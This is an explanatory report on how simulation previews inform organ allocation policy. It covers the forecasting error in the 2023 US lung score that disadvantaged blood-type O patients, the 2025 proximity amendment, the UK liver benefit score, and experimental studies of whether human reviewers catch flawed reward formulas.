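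### A lung amendment that favours proximity

On 20 November 2025, the OPTN's board raised the weight on proximity in the lung score from 10 to 15 per cent and cut the other weights in proportion. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), HRSA had found that more lungs had gone to patients out of the official order since the 2023 policy began, and the board hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals at the top of each list would make the order easier to follow. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and expires after a year unless the board makes it permanent.

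The board approved the change under an emergency procedure, which puts public comment after approval (OPTN, 2026). The lung committee, the experts closest to the policy, had already voted "unanimously not to change" the points, according to a record quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the change.

The board raised the weight from 10 to 15 per cent and also replaced the rating scale for distance. On a 100-point score, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor hospital used to get 1.25 points fewer for distance than one 400 nautical miles away. Under the new formula the difference is 9 points. Raising the weight alone would have made it 1.9 points. A tool with sliders only for the weights would not have shown most of this change.

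Patients with blood type O can only take organs from type O donors, so they get extra points to compensate. Under the old scale, they got 4.7 points more than patients with type A, far more than they lost by being 600 miles farther from the donor. Under the new one, they get 4.4 points more, which makes up for only about half of what they now lose at that distance. The board had already raised type O patients' priority in September 2023, after an error in the lung simulations had hidden their disadvantage.

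Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University tested the amendment by replay, using data on 3,917 adult candidates at 61 transplant centres, according to the trade magazine RT's report on their study in *CHEST*. Of the candidates ranked in the top ten under the previous rules, 23.9 per cent fell out of the top ten under the new ones, and type O candidates lost the most priority. The researchers also estimated how many compatible donors each centre could draw on after allowing for distance. Under the previous rules, this number was about 30 per cent lower in the West than in the Midwest. The amendment would reduce it in every region and widen the gaps between regions.

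The replay is good evidence that the amendment reorders the list substantially and that the burden falls on people who were already hard to match, but it is weaker evidence of overall harm. Whenever one patient drops out of the top ten, another moves in, and the replay does not forecast how many of either group will die. It also compares two official lists, although the board acted because more lungs were being allocated outside the official order. If the new order is easier to follow, some patients could do better in practice despite a lower rank. Finding out requires data from after the change, which the network plans to collect.

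### Tools for thresholds, written rules and evacuations

Outside transplantation, most tools for exploring alternatives were built for other kinds of decision. Google released its What-If Tool in 2018 for examining trained models, such as one that predicts who will repay a loan. The user can move the score above which an applicant is accepted, or set how much a wrong acceptance matters relative to a wrong refusal. The tool then recalculates the errors for each group without changing the model's predictions. Its developers reported on how several organisations used it. Their reports are useful for design but do not measure whether anyone chose better thresholds. The tool treats each applicant separately. When the number of calls or organs is fixed, lowering the threshold for one group means raising it for others, and an allocation tool would have to show both changes.

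Yu and colleagues took a step toward this in 2020 with an interface that let people compare many models for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Users could see each model's trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment of different groups, and choose among the models. In an online experiment and interviews with experts, the interface helped people understand these trade-offs. Measuring understanding is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether people then choose what they would want on reflection.

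*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) lets experts change written instructions instead of numbers. It is for small groups that draft rules for how a language model should handle sensitive questions. After editing a rule, the experts can rerun the model on sample conversations and see how its answers change. The researchers tested the system with 22 experts in mental health and law, in eight groups. With PolicyPad, experts wrote more rules that were new relative to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines than with a baseline tool. Some of these rules covered when the model should refer a user to a human expert. The result suggests that quick feedback helps experts think of things the developers had left out, though new rules are not always good ones.

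*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates the evacuation of a university graduation ceremony with 12,278 people. Users can rewrite an announcement, close an exit, move staff or add a fire. A language model then generates each affected person's intended destination and a reason for it, and a separate program calculates how the crowd moves. Users can compare different versions of the evacuation and ask any simulated person why they went the way they did.

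Five emergency planners tried WhatIf on three disasters. They repeatedly branched and compared alternatives instead of grading one fixed plan, and they found weaknesses in their planning that they had not recognised before. They relied on individual cases as well as totals. This is encouraging for previews, since group charts leave out a lot and a health worker might learn more by opening the records of ten women who lost their calls. However, a small language model generates the people in WhatIf, so their surprising behaviour may reveal a flaw in the plan or a flaw in the model, and five planners' impressions are not enough to establish which.

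### Who draws up the options

Exploring alternative objectives could improve judgement because people often don't know what they want until they see what they would have to give up for it. A tool that returns results in seconds lets them find out before they commit. Papalexopoulos and colleagues make this argument for organ allocation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) recommends comparing alternative goals as a general design pattern, but supports it only with hypothetical cases.

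However, whoever builds the tool decides what can vary, and a user who has tried hundreds of combinations may feel better informed than the range of options justifies. In the four new kidney policies, six of the ten weights are identical, and those six make up about 82 per cent of the total. This overlap follows from limits that the committee had mostly agreed on beforehand. But those limits mostly took the current system as the minimum, so a member who thought it gave some group too much would not have found a policy reflecting that view among the four.

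The lung committee's choice is hard to interpret for the same reason. It adopted the 10 per cent that the analysts had highlighted, but members may have used the chart to inform their judgement or simply followed it. A bend in a curve looks like a natural place to stop, but where it appears depends partly on how the axes are scaled, and stopping there implies a view about how many extra miles are worth one life. SRTR's final simulations tried 15 and 20 per cent but nothing below 10, so a member who wanted to save a few more lives at almost any distance had less evidence to consult.

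A preview also tends to hide the downsides that the simulator leaves out. The optimiser could shrink regional gaps by allowing longer journeys, and D2 went furthest in that direction. The chart showed the gaps but not the transport bills or the hours that organs spent without a blood supply. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) adds that hospitals and the organisations that recover organs change their behaviour when the rules change. A curve drawn from past behaviour cannot show this.

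Searching thousands of policies makes such errors more dangerous, because the top-ranked policies are often those whose results the simulator overestimates. The MIT analysts' simulator overestimated transplant rates for some groups whose antibodies make them hard to match. The analysts warned that an optimiser set to equalise the rates could take kidneys away from the people it was supposed to help, so they kept the antibody priorities close to current policy. A committee comparing only four hand-drafted policies would have been less exposed to this problem.

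Still, the old method also shaped the committee's choice, probably more so. When each simulation took hours and each round took months, the few people who drafted the options controlled nearly everything the committee could consider. The kidney committee also took an active part, questioning an axis, asking for the extremes as well as the median, and asking about costs that nobody had modelled. Its most important correction, the steeper scale for antibodies, followed a conventional report on four fixed policies, so fast exploration does not replace a slow and thorough look at a shortlist.

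Some of the framing is easy to reduce. Before seeing any curve, members could write down the outcomes they would accept, and the analysts could add a few policies that deliberately break one of the agreed limits. Each simulation takes 15 seconds, so the extra policies would mostly take up the committee's time.

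## When the forecast itself is wrong

The preview of the 2023 US lung allocation policy is the best-documented case of a forecast that was wrong about who would gain. In the simulations, patients with blood type O got more transplants under every option the committee considered, but they got fewer after the policy changed.

Type O patients can take lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs suit patients of every blood type. In 2019, 1,375 of 2,751 lung donors had type O, so type O patients could accept lungs from 50 per cent of donors, compared with 62 per cent for type B, 86 per cent for type A and all donors for type AB (Swanner, 2023, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*). The old rules compensated by generally offering lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type. The composite allocation score dropped that preference, so a very ill patient with a compatible type could go ahead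 of a healthier patient with the identical type. Points for blood type were supposed to protect type O patients instead.

### How type O came to be worth 0.455 points

The lung committee used one scale for three traits that make a suitable donor hard to find: blood type, antibodies and height. Each trait could earn up to 5 of the 100 points. If p is the proportion of donors a patient cannot accept because of the trait, then

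points = 5 × (100^p − 1) ÷ 99

For type O, p is 0.5002, which gives 0.455 points. Type B gets 0.244, type A gets 0.046 and type AB gets nothing. The curve rises slowly, then steeply near the end, so a patient whose antibodies rule out 99 per cent of donors gets about 4.8 points. OPTN (2021) explains in its paper for the board that the committee wanted this shape because the difference between matching one donor in 100 and matching two matters far more to a patient than the difference between matching 97 and matching 98. OPTN also said in the paper that type O patients would get less than half of the available points, but they got less than a tenth.

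The scale works better for antibodies than for blood type because it counts the donors a patient can accept but ignores how many other patients can accept the same donors. Everybody on the list can accept a type O lung, yet the scale gave a type O patient 0.41 more points than a type A patient, while expected survival without a transplant was worth up to 25 points.

### A forecast in which type O gained

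SRTR simulated the old rules and six versions of the new score, ten times each. *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant* (Wey, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports that the transplant rate for type O candidates rose under all six. Under the version that the network later adopted, the type O rate rose from 1.54 to 1.85 transplants per patient-year, while the type A rate fell from 2.05 to 1.38. Deaths among type O candidates on the waiting list fell from 237 to 119. Chance could not explain the gain in the type O transplant rate, because the rate ranged only from 1.49 to 1.57 across runs under the old rules and from 1.81 to 1.89 under the new ones.

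The committee had seen the same pattern in a first round of simulations in February 2021. On 25 March, analysts from MIT added trade-off curves showing that more weight on the three biological traits produced wider gaps between blood types, and suggested that the weight might even be zero. According to the OPTN (2021) summary of that meeting, members worried that type O candidates would lose out, because all the other candidates could also take lungs from type O donors. But they were also wary of overcompensating, and they settled on a small priority for type O candidates, who did later lose out.

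Six days later the committee set the combined weight of the three traits at 15 per cent, after considering up to 17. According to the OPTN (2021) summary, it also looked at sample lists that used a straight-line scale instead of the steep curve, but kept the curve. Swanner confirms that the forecast influenced the decision. The committee had considered giving blood type more weight, but believed this would be unfair to everyone else because the simulations showed type O gaining anyway.

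The forecast therefore did more harm than having no forecast for blood type. Without one, members would still have had their own sound reasoning from 25 March. Once they had the modelled figures, their worry seemed to be resolved, and they decided against a safeguard they might otherwise have adopted.

It is harder to say how much protection they gave up. At a combined weight of 17 per cent, type O candidates would have received 0.52 points instead of 0.46, which would hardly have helped. On the steep curve, blood type would have needed a weight of about 55 per cent to give them 5 points. The straight-line scale would have made a real difference by giving them 2.5 points. Members kept the curve largely for antibody patients, but if the forecast had shown type O candidates doing worse, members would have had a strong reason to score blood type separately.

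### What happened after launch

The new policy took effect on 9 March 2023. The committee had asked for transplants by blood type in its monitoring plan, and in July it received the figures for the first three months. Type O patients had received 276 transplants, compared with 308 in the three months before the change, while patients of every other blood type had received more than before. Type O's share of all transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, although about half the people on the waiting list still had type O. Because the total number of transplants rose by about 16 per cent, type O patients would have received roughly 357 if they had kept their old share.

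Further analysis showed that the share of lungs from type O donors that went to type O patients fell from 86.3 per cent before the change to 67.5 per cent afterwards. Type O patients were waiting longer. They were about as ill as other patients when they joined the list, but significantly more ill by the time they received a transplant.

SRTR's staff then looked for why the simulations had predicted a change in the wrong direction. They found that the simulator let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the type O transplants in the forecast were medically impossible. The real matching system screened out incompatible donors, so no patient received a lung of the wrong blood type. The programming fault affected only the preview, but the committee had that preview when it chose the points for the real system.

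### A check that takes one line

Type O patients can receive only type O lungs, so in a correct simulation

type O share of transplants = share of lungs from type O donors × share of those lungs that go to type O patients

In the forecast for the new policy, type O patients received 51.1 per cent of transplants. Since half of the donors in 2019 had type O, 102 per cent of type O lungs would have had to go to type O patients. The share of type O donors varies somewhat, and the real figures for 2023 imply a share of about 53 per cent. Even at that share, 96 per cent of type O lungs would have had to go to type O patients, compared with 86 per cent under the old rules, which gave those patients preference.

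A table of donor blood type against recipient blood type would have exposed the fault, because the simulation should never give a type O patient a lung from a type A, B or AB donor. Wey and colleagues' report runs to 128 pages and breaks down its results by more than a dozen traits of patients and hospitals, but its table of contents lists no section on the donor's blood type. The network added such a table to its monitoring in 2023. An equally simple check had already revealed an error in the inputs. The weights that the committee approved on 31 March 2021 added up to 105 per cent, and its leaders resolved this on a later call.

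Comparing the simulator with real results under the old rules would probably not have revealed the fault. The simulated share for type O under those rules was 45.6 per cent, and the real share just before the change was 45.8. The old rules sorted candidates into classes by blood type, which presumably kept incompatible patients off the simulated lists too. The new score had no such classes. A simulator can therefore closely match results under the current rules and still be wrong about a rule that works differently.

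### Whether anyone questioned the result

According to OPTN (2021), an attendee asked on 18 February 2021 how well SRTR's models had predicted the effects of earlier lung changes. Staff replied that they had studied one such change, and that the numbers "weren't perfect" but the direction had been right. A member who asked a similar question on 1 April was told more bluntly that the estimates had not been close, though the trends and the shapes of the curves were similar (OPTN, 2021). Both answers implied that the committee could trust the direction of the forecast, but that direction was wrong for type O.

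The summaries of the meetings on 18 February, 25 and 31 March, and 10 and 17 June do not mention anyone asking whether the gain for type O was possible. SRTR presented the final results on 10 June. The summary of that meeting covers age, urgency, diagnosis and hospital size, but not blood type (OPTN, 2021). Members asked for a further breakdown by type of insurance. A week later, staff asked whether any group would need protection during the changeover. The chair had given this considerable thought and could not think of one (OPTN, 2021), and the committee voted 13 to 0 to send the proposal out for public comment. Peer reviewers also missed the error. Valapour and colleagues published the forecast in 2022 as *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* and issued a correction in 2024.

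Members and staff doubted some of the simulator's results. It forecast that the share of child recipients who died within two years of a transplant would rise from 34 to 52 per cent. SRTR's staff suspected an artefact. The survival model for children used only one predictor, whether the donor was over 20, and the new rules gave adolescents more lungs from adults. The staff were probably right, but nobody seems to have looked for the cause of any welcome result as they did for this alarming one.

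### The repair, and what the error cost

The committee used two methods to choose new points. The MIT analysts ran an older version of the simulator with the blood type fault corrected, and SRTR replayed real match lists from March to July 2023. If the older version also contained the fault in 2021, the trade-off curves and SRTR's simulations were not independent evidence, although they seemed to support each other at the time.

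Committee leaders compared 11 scales and sent six to the full committee. They found that changing the scale helped type O patients more than raising the weight did, with less effect on deaths overall. The scale they chose is

u = p ÷ 0.5002

points = 5 × (25^u − 1) ÷ 24

Dividing by 0.5002, the value of p for type O, makes u equal to 1 for type O patients, so they get all 5 points. Replacing 100 with 25 makes the curve less steep.

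| Blood type | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

A straight-line version would also have given 5 points to type O, but 3.8 to type B and 1.4 to type A. In the replay, this version raised the median distance between donor and recipient hospitals to 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 under the scale the committee chose and 359 under the policy in force at the time. The network allowed two weeks for public comment instead of the usual 45 days or more, and the new points took effect on 27 September 2023.

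*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared adult candidates in the six and a half months before the repair with those in the six and a half months after it, adjusting for urgency, expected survival after a transplant, height, antibodies and hospital. Before the repair, type O candidates received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of type A candidates. Afterwards, their rate was 0.52 times that earlier type A rate, an increase of 29 per cent. Type O candidates still had the lowest rate of any blood type, and a more recent review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, also finds that their disadvantage persists.

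Lyden and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the repaired points had applied from the start. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 81), and patients with types A and B about 58 fewer. Deaths would have fallen by 4.6 among type O patients and risen by 4.8 among patients with types A and B, leaving total deaths at about 105. The method assumes that the repair did not change the total number of transplants, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The results suggest that the error affected who died much more than how many people died, so a committee that looked only at total deaths would have seen almost no difference between the faulty points and the repaired ones.

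The new policy may still have helped type O patients in one respect. Their unadjusted death rate on the waiting list fell by about 32 per cent after March 2023, even though their transplant rate fell by about 15 per cent. Under the score, more lungs went to the most urgent patients of every blood type, so a larger share of type O transplants seems to have gone to patients who would otherwise have died soonest.

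The repair also unintentionally narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter candidates, although nobody had changed the points for height. Before the repair, a candidate 175 centimetres tall received transplants at a rate 65 per cent higher than one of 160 centimetres. Afterwards, the rate was 42 per cent higher. This change was welcome because shorter patients have more trouble finding lungs that fit, but Lyden and colleagues warn that changing one part of a composite score can alter the influence of the others in ways that are hard to predict.

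Estimates of how many transplants type O patients lost vary widely. The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports that the network estimated about 35 for the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated that the error caused 138 lost transplants. Lyden and colleagues' estimate of 58 comes from comparing the faulty points with the repaired ones. Type O patients were still behind under the repaired points, so a comparison with the old rules would probably give a larger number.

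The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the network had disclosed the error in the middle of a monitoring report, "hidden in plain sight". The network told the Chicago Tribune that it keeps its analysis of the cause confidential so that participants will be candid. That is reasonable within an organisation, but it prevents people who build similar simulators from learning how this fault got past testing.

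Monitoring found the problem about four months after launch, which is fairly quick, and it helped that the committee had planned to monitor blood type. But patients waited longer in the meantime. Members of the public raised a similar objection in comments on OPTN's proposal for the later amendment, which favours proximity. William Simmons, a lung patient, objected to replacing extensive modelling with "minimal modeling" and a plan to catch problems afterwards. Neeraj Sinha pointed out that the amendment was the third change to type O's priority since March 2023 and that nobody had published a model of their combined effect.

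### How well other forecasts have held up

The forecast that failed on blood type was remarkably good on distance.

| Lung policy of 2023 | Simulated, old rules | Simulated, new rules | Actual, before | Actual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 193 | 359 |
| Type O share of transplants | 45.6% | 51.1% | 45.8% | 35.4% |

The two forecasts depended on different parts of the program, so the accuracy of the distance figures was weak evidence about the other forecast, though a committee might well have taken it as a sign that the simulator was reliable. The simulation also showed practically no change in the total number of transplants, while the real total rose by 11.2 per cent in the first six months. This is not really a failure, since the simulator used the same donors for every policy and could not predict their number.

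Forecasts of organ allocation go wrong for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. One is a coding fault, as in the lung case, which makes the program do something its designers did not intend. Such faults often produce impossible results, such as an incompatible transplant, a patient who receives an organ after dying, or more transplants than organs, and a program can check for these automatically. A second team can catch other faults by writing its own simulator from the written rules, without borrowing the first team's code.

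A program with outdated data works as intended but describes a population that no longer exists. The US simulators draw their donors and candidates from past records. *Creating synthetic populations in transplantation* links inaccurate projections from such models to rapid changes in who donates and who needs an organ, and proposes generating artificial populations that a user can adjust. The records may be very old. *Increasing Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black and Asian Patients* tested a proposal to give more type B patients kidneys from certain type A donors, but had to use the 2010 waiting list because the official software could not run on later data. The 2021 lung simulations used recent records, from 2018 and 2019, and fresher data would not have fixed their error.

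Changes in behaviour are the hardest to deal with, because a program that perfectly describes how doctors acted under the old rule may still be wrong about how they will act under the new one. The official liver simulator uses past decisions to estimate whether a hospital will accept an organ. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* points out that those decisions date from when livers were shared less widely, so distance has a stronger influence on acceptance in the model. If hospitals get used to accepting livers from farther away, the forecast for a policy of wider sharing will be wrong. SRTR's staff similarly warned the lung committee in March 2021 that acceptance would probably change and was difficult to model.

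Doctors may also change how they treat patients. In 2018 the United States gave higher priority for donor hearts to groups at high risk of dying on the waiting list, including patients on short-term mechanical support for their circulation. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* reports that use of this support has since increased and varies between hospitals. Some of the increase may be medically justified, and some may be an attempt to move patients up the list. Either way, a preview that assumed the same treatments as before would have underestimated the number of patients in the favoured group.

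Modelling these decisions can help. In its developers' tests, the kidney simulator *simKAP* matched real results best in almost all scenarios when it included both doctors' decisions about offers and changes in the waiting list. A committee could also ask for the preview under several assumptions, such as hospitals accepting distant organs as often as before, somewhat more often, and much more often. If the policy looks good under only one of them, the committee knows that approving it means relying on that assumption.

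Newer simulators have been tested more thoroughly against real results. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster lung simulator that closely matches national data and keeps the main decision rules in separate modules. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* simulated the period from 2006 to 2017 and produced waiting lists, transplant numbers and age distributions very similar to the historical ones. These results are encouraging, and a simulator that fails such a test should not be used. But the faulty lung simulator also came very close to type O's real share under the old rules. A more demanding test is to forecast the effects of a policy change and then compare the forecast for each group with what happened. The lung committee heard of only one such study, which found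 that the forecast numbers were far from the actual ones.

### The UK liver score and younger patients

The United Kingdom's forecast of the total benefit from a new liver policy seems to have been broadly right, and the dispute is about who receives that benefit. Since March 2018, the UK has ranked most adult candidates for livers from brain-dead donors by a Transplant Benefit Score. One statistical model predicts how much of the next five years a patient would live with the liver on offer, another predicts the same without a transplant, and the score is the first prediction minus the second.

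*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how simulations led to the UK's method of ranking patients for donor livers. The simulations used records that had not been used to build the models, and compared ranking patients by need, by expected survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two predictions. Ranking by the difference came out best when the options were judged by deaths on the waiting list and years of life. Deaths on the list fell significantly after the method was adopted. But both measures are totals, so neither can show whether a policy favours one age group over another.

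Critics have since argued that the score puts younger patients at a disadvantage (for example, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*). Much of the argument concerns the five-year limit. Suppose a woman of 30 would live 4.6 of the next five years with a transplant and 3.5 without one, while a man of 62 would live 4.3 with a transplant and 2.3 without. Her score is 1.1 years and his is 2.0, so he comes first. If the transplant would give her another 30 years and him another 12, most of her benefit falls outside the five years that count.

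One reply is that the man needs the liver sooner, and that the woman has a better chance of surviving until the next one. The fall in deaths gives this some support. But the reply holds only if she gets a liver in time, and new patients may keep ranking above someone whose score stays low because of her age. Total deaths are not enough to settle this, so we would also need to compare how often younger and older patients with equally severe disease receive a transplant, and how many in each group die waiting. A simulation could have made the same comparison before 2018, because it already tracks each patient's age.

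## Whether reviewers notice a mistake that is in front of them

Even an accurate preview that shows the right groups prevents a mistake only if the reviewer notices the bad result and stops the change. Describing how well a reviewer does this takes two numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of mistaken directives that the reviewer stops, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound directives that the reviewer stops.

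Suppose 10 of 100 directives are mistaken, and a reviewer stops 60 per cent of the mistaken ones and 20 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Stopped | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| All | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The review cuts the share of mistaken directives among those adopted from 10 to about 5 per cent, but three out of every four directives the reviewer stops are sound. The reviewer is right 78 times out of 100. Someone who approved everything would be right 90 times without catching any mistakes, so the overall percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure here.

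This review prevents 6 mistakes and blocks 18 sound changes, so it is worth having if a mistaken directive does more than three times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. If only 2 directives in 100 were mistaken, the same reviewer would stop about one of them along with 20 sound ones, and a mistaken directive would have to do about 16 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. Nobody knows how common mistaken directives are. Blocking a sound directive may do fairly little harm, though, if the manager can reword it and try again the same day.

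### The lack of a direct test

Nobody appears to have measured either rate for allocation previews. The DLM paper by Behari and colleagues and the papers on PRIORITY2REWARD and the Social Choice Language Model report no experiment in which human reviewers had to find planted mistakes. The lung committee approved a change after being shown an impossible forecast, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

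A later paper, *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), studies a similar question for automated agents in general. It looks at how to help users judge whether their own feedback has improved an agent's policy, since feedback can also introduce unwanted behaviour. It builds on earlier proposals to highlight the situations in which two policies act differently. In a calling program, that would mean listing the women whom only one of the two policies would call.

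The other evidence comes from experiments on simpler tasks for which the researchers knew the right answer.

### Writing a formula and choosing between two

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to write a reward function for a small puzzle. A simulated creature moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to keep it fed as much of the time as possible. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to train agents, look at the results and adjust the numbers.

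One correct function gives a point whenever the creature is not hungry and nothing otherwise. Yet 16 of the 30 participants submitted a function whose best policy was not the intended one in at least some layouts of the grid. One expert gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty and took away 0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Under those values, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, and only 30 per cent mentioned how the points would add up over time. A manager who weights groups by how much they deserve help, without considering how the weights change the ranking, could make the same mistake.

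Seeing the results only partly protected these experts from mistakes, probably in part because each training run used a single random layout. Of the 30 functions, 25 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. Opposite corners make up a third of the possible layouts, so an expert who tried the final function once had a two-in-three chance of missing the hard case. A preview that uses one district's records could miss hard cases in a similar way.

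The experts also abandoned good functions. Of 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. That figure may exaggerate their poor judgement, because the researchers tested the functions with their own algorithms, not the participants'.

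These figures don't measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, because the participants were writing functions rather than reviewing them, and nobody counted the bad functions that they tried and rightly rejected. They were also specialists in the algorithm, while a health manager knows the women and the district. Still, if more than half of the specialists got four numbers wrong when they could see the results, it would be unwise to assume that managers will reliably spot a bad formula from its effects.

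Practitioners can struggle to pick the better of two finished formulas, even though choosing might be easier than writing one. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same puzzle but gave 11 practitioners two reward functions at a time and asked which better matched an expert's preferences. Participants could consult video clips of 12 attempts at the puzzle, ranked from best to worst. They picked the better function 65 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. One complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess".

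The researchers then added a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how closely a function's ranking of cases agrees with the expert's. If there are no ties, it is

score = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

In an example from the paper, a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten and completes the rest safely averages 4 points, so the function ranks it above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. These four options make six pairs, and if people agree with the function about the other five, the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

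Participants picked the better function 93 per cent of the time when they could see the score, and 95 per cent when they also had a chart of the two rankings. But the test favoured the score. The expert was imaginary, and the ranking came from the same measure that the researchers used to decide which function was better, so the score partly revealed the answer.

In a follow-up with a harder task and a real person's preferences, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see how many points their current weights gave to each landing in a set of paired clips, and six also saw the score. Agents trained with those six people's final weights touched down on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were small,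 so the standard errors are large (18 and 20 percentage points), and the difference only just reaches the usual threshold for significance in a one-sided test. The group without the score could still have checked its weights against the expert's choices one pair at a time, so adding up the agreements for people seems to have helped them more than just showing them the pairs.

A preview could borrow this idea by having the manager rank a dozen invented outcomes before seeing any forecast. For instance, the manager would decide whether having 10 more low-income mothers listening and 20 fewer others is better than no change. The program would then report how often the new formula agreed with the manager's ranking. This should expose a formula that departs from what the manager wants, including one with the wrong weights, but not a mistake in what the manager wants, because the ranking would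 contain the same mistake.

### Working out what a policy will do from a summary

No display covers every case, so a reviewer also has to infer what a policy will do in the cases it leaves out. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested this with 147 online participants, who studied examples of an agent's choices and then predicted nine other choices. In one version, the agent used blood test results to choose among four combinations of drugs for HIV, with the names disguised. In the other, it crossed a grid of coloured tiles. The researchers picked the examples in two ways, to suit either people who copy the most similar example or people who try to work out the agent's goal.

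| | Examples for copying | Examples for inferring the goal | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured tiles | 38% | 37% | 20% |

Computer programs that generalised from the examples in the intended way got between 67 and 100 per cent of the same questions right, so the examples contained much more information than people took from them. In the drug task, 78 per cent of participants said they had looked for similar cases, which explains why examples suited to copying worked better. In the tile task, the 20 people who described working out the agent's goal got 66 per cent right, compared with 27 per cent for the 11 who described copying. Participants chose their own methods, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

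*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked participants which of four goals an agent in a video game was pursuing. The two kinds of explanation that described the agent's future outcomes did best, which is encouraging for forecasts, but participants using them were right only 53.0 and 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With another kind of explanation, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The study suggests that losing a life was easier to recognise from a breakdown of expected rewards because it was the only goal with negative rewards. The other three goals took more attention to tell apart.

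A manager reading a preview has an easier job than these participants, because the manager knows the setting and a bar chart shows the number of calls to each group. The job becomes hard again when the loss falls on people with a combination of traits that has no separate bar. Catching gross errors also doesn't show that a reviewer will catch subtle ones. A reviewer who would certainly notice that calls had moved away from the poorest women might not notice that the formula had left out those who share a family phone.

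### More detail and fewer corrections

A designer might put the formula on the screen next to the charts to help reviewers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. For the apartments used in the comparison, the model made the same predictions for everyone. Its formula had either two features or eight, and only some participants saw it.

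The model's known flaw was that it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who did not, even though those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. The second experiment scaled the prices down to ordinary American levels and produced the same results. Evidently, a reviewer can understand a formula quite well and still miss its mistakes.

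The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment they added a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People then corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the formula also made no significant difference in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before the model appeared. Writing an estimate first may have made them look at the apartment more carefully, but this explanation is less certain because that experiment differed from the others in several ways.

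Participants also made the opposite error. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it. This resembles a false alarm, and an experiment with only faulty predictions would not have shown it.

The participants were members of the public judging one price at a time, and anyone who has looked for a flat could recognise the flaw. The warning is probably the most useful result for a preview, but the researchers knew in advance which apartments to mark. Software can flag a group that loses all its calls, but it cannot determine whether the manager wanted that.

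### Choosing cases that expose an error

Sometimes a faulty formula has no visible effect on the cases in the preview. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) describe an agent that had to reach a goal block on a grid. A neural network learned the reward from past examples. It should have given a point for reaching the block, but it learned to give one whenever no block was visible. Both rules gave the same rewards in the examples, because the agent covers the block when it gets there. Agents trained on the faulty reward did practically as well as agents trained on the true one, so nobody could have found the fault by watching them. The researchers found it by inventing cases. When they removed the block, the function still gave nearly a full point.

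The DLM's formulas for "technically challenged" women have a similar problem. They scored well partly because the wrong features happened to correlate with the right ones, so a preview on the same records would look good. Adding an invented woman who borrows her mother-in-law's phone and has no other favoured trait to the preview would show that something was missing.

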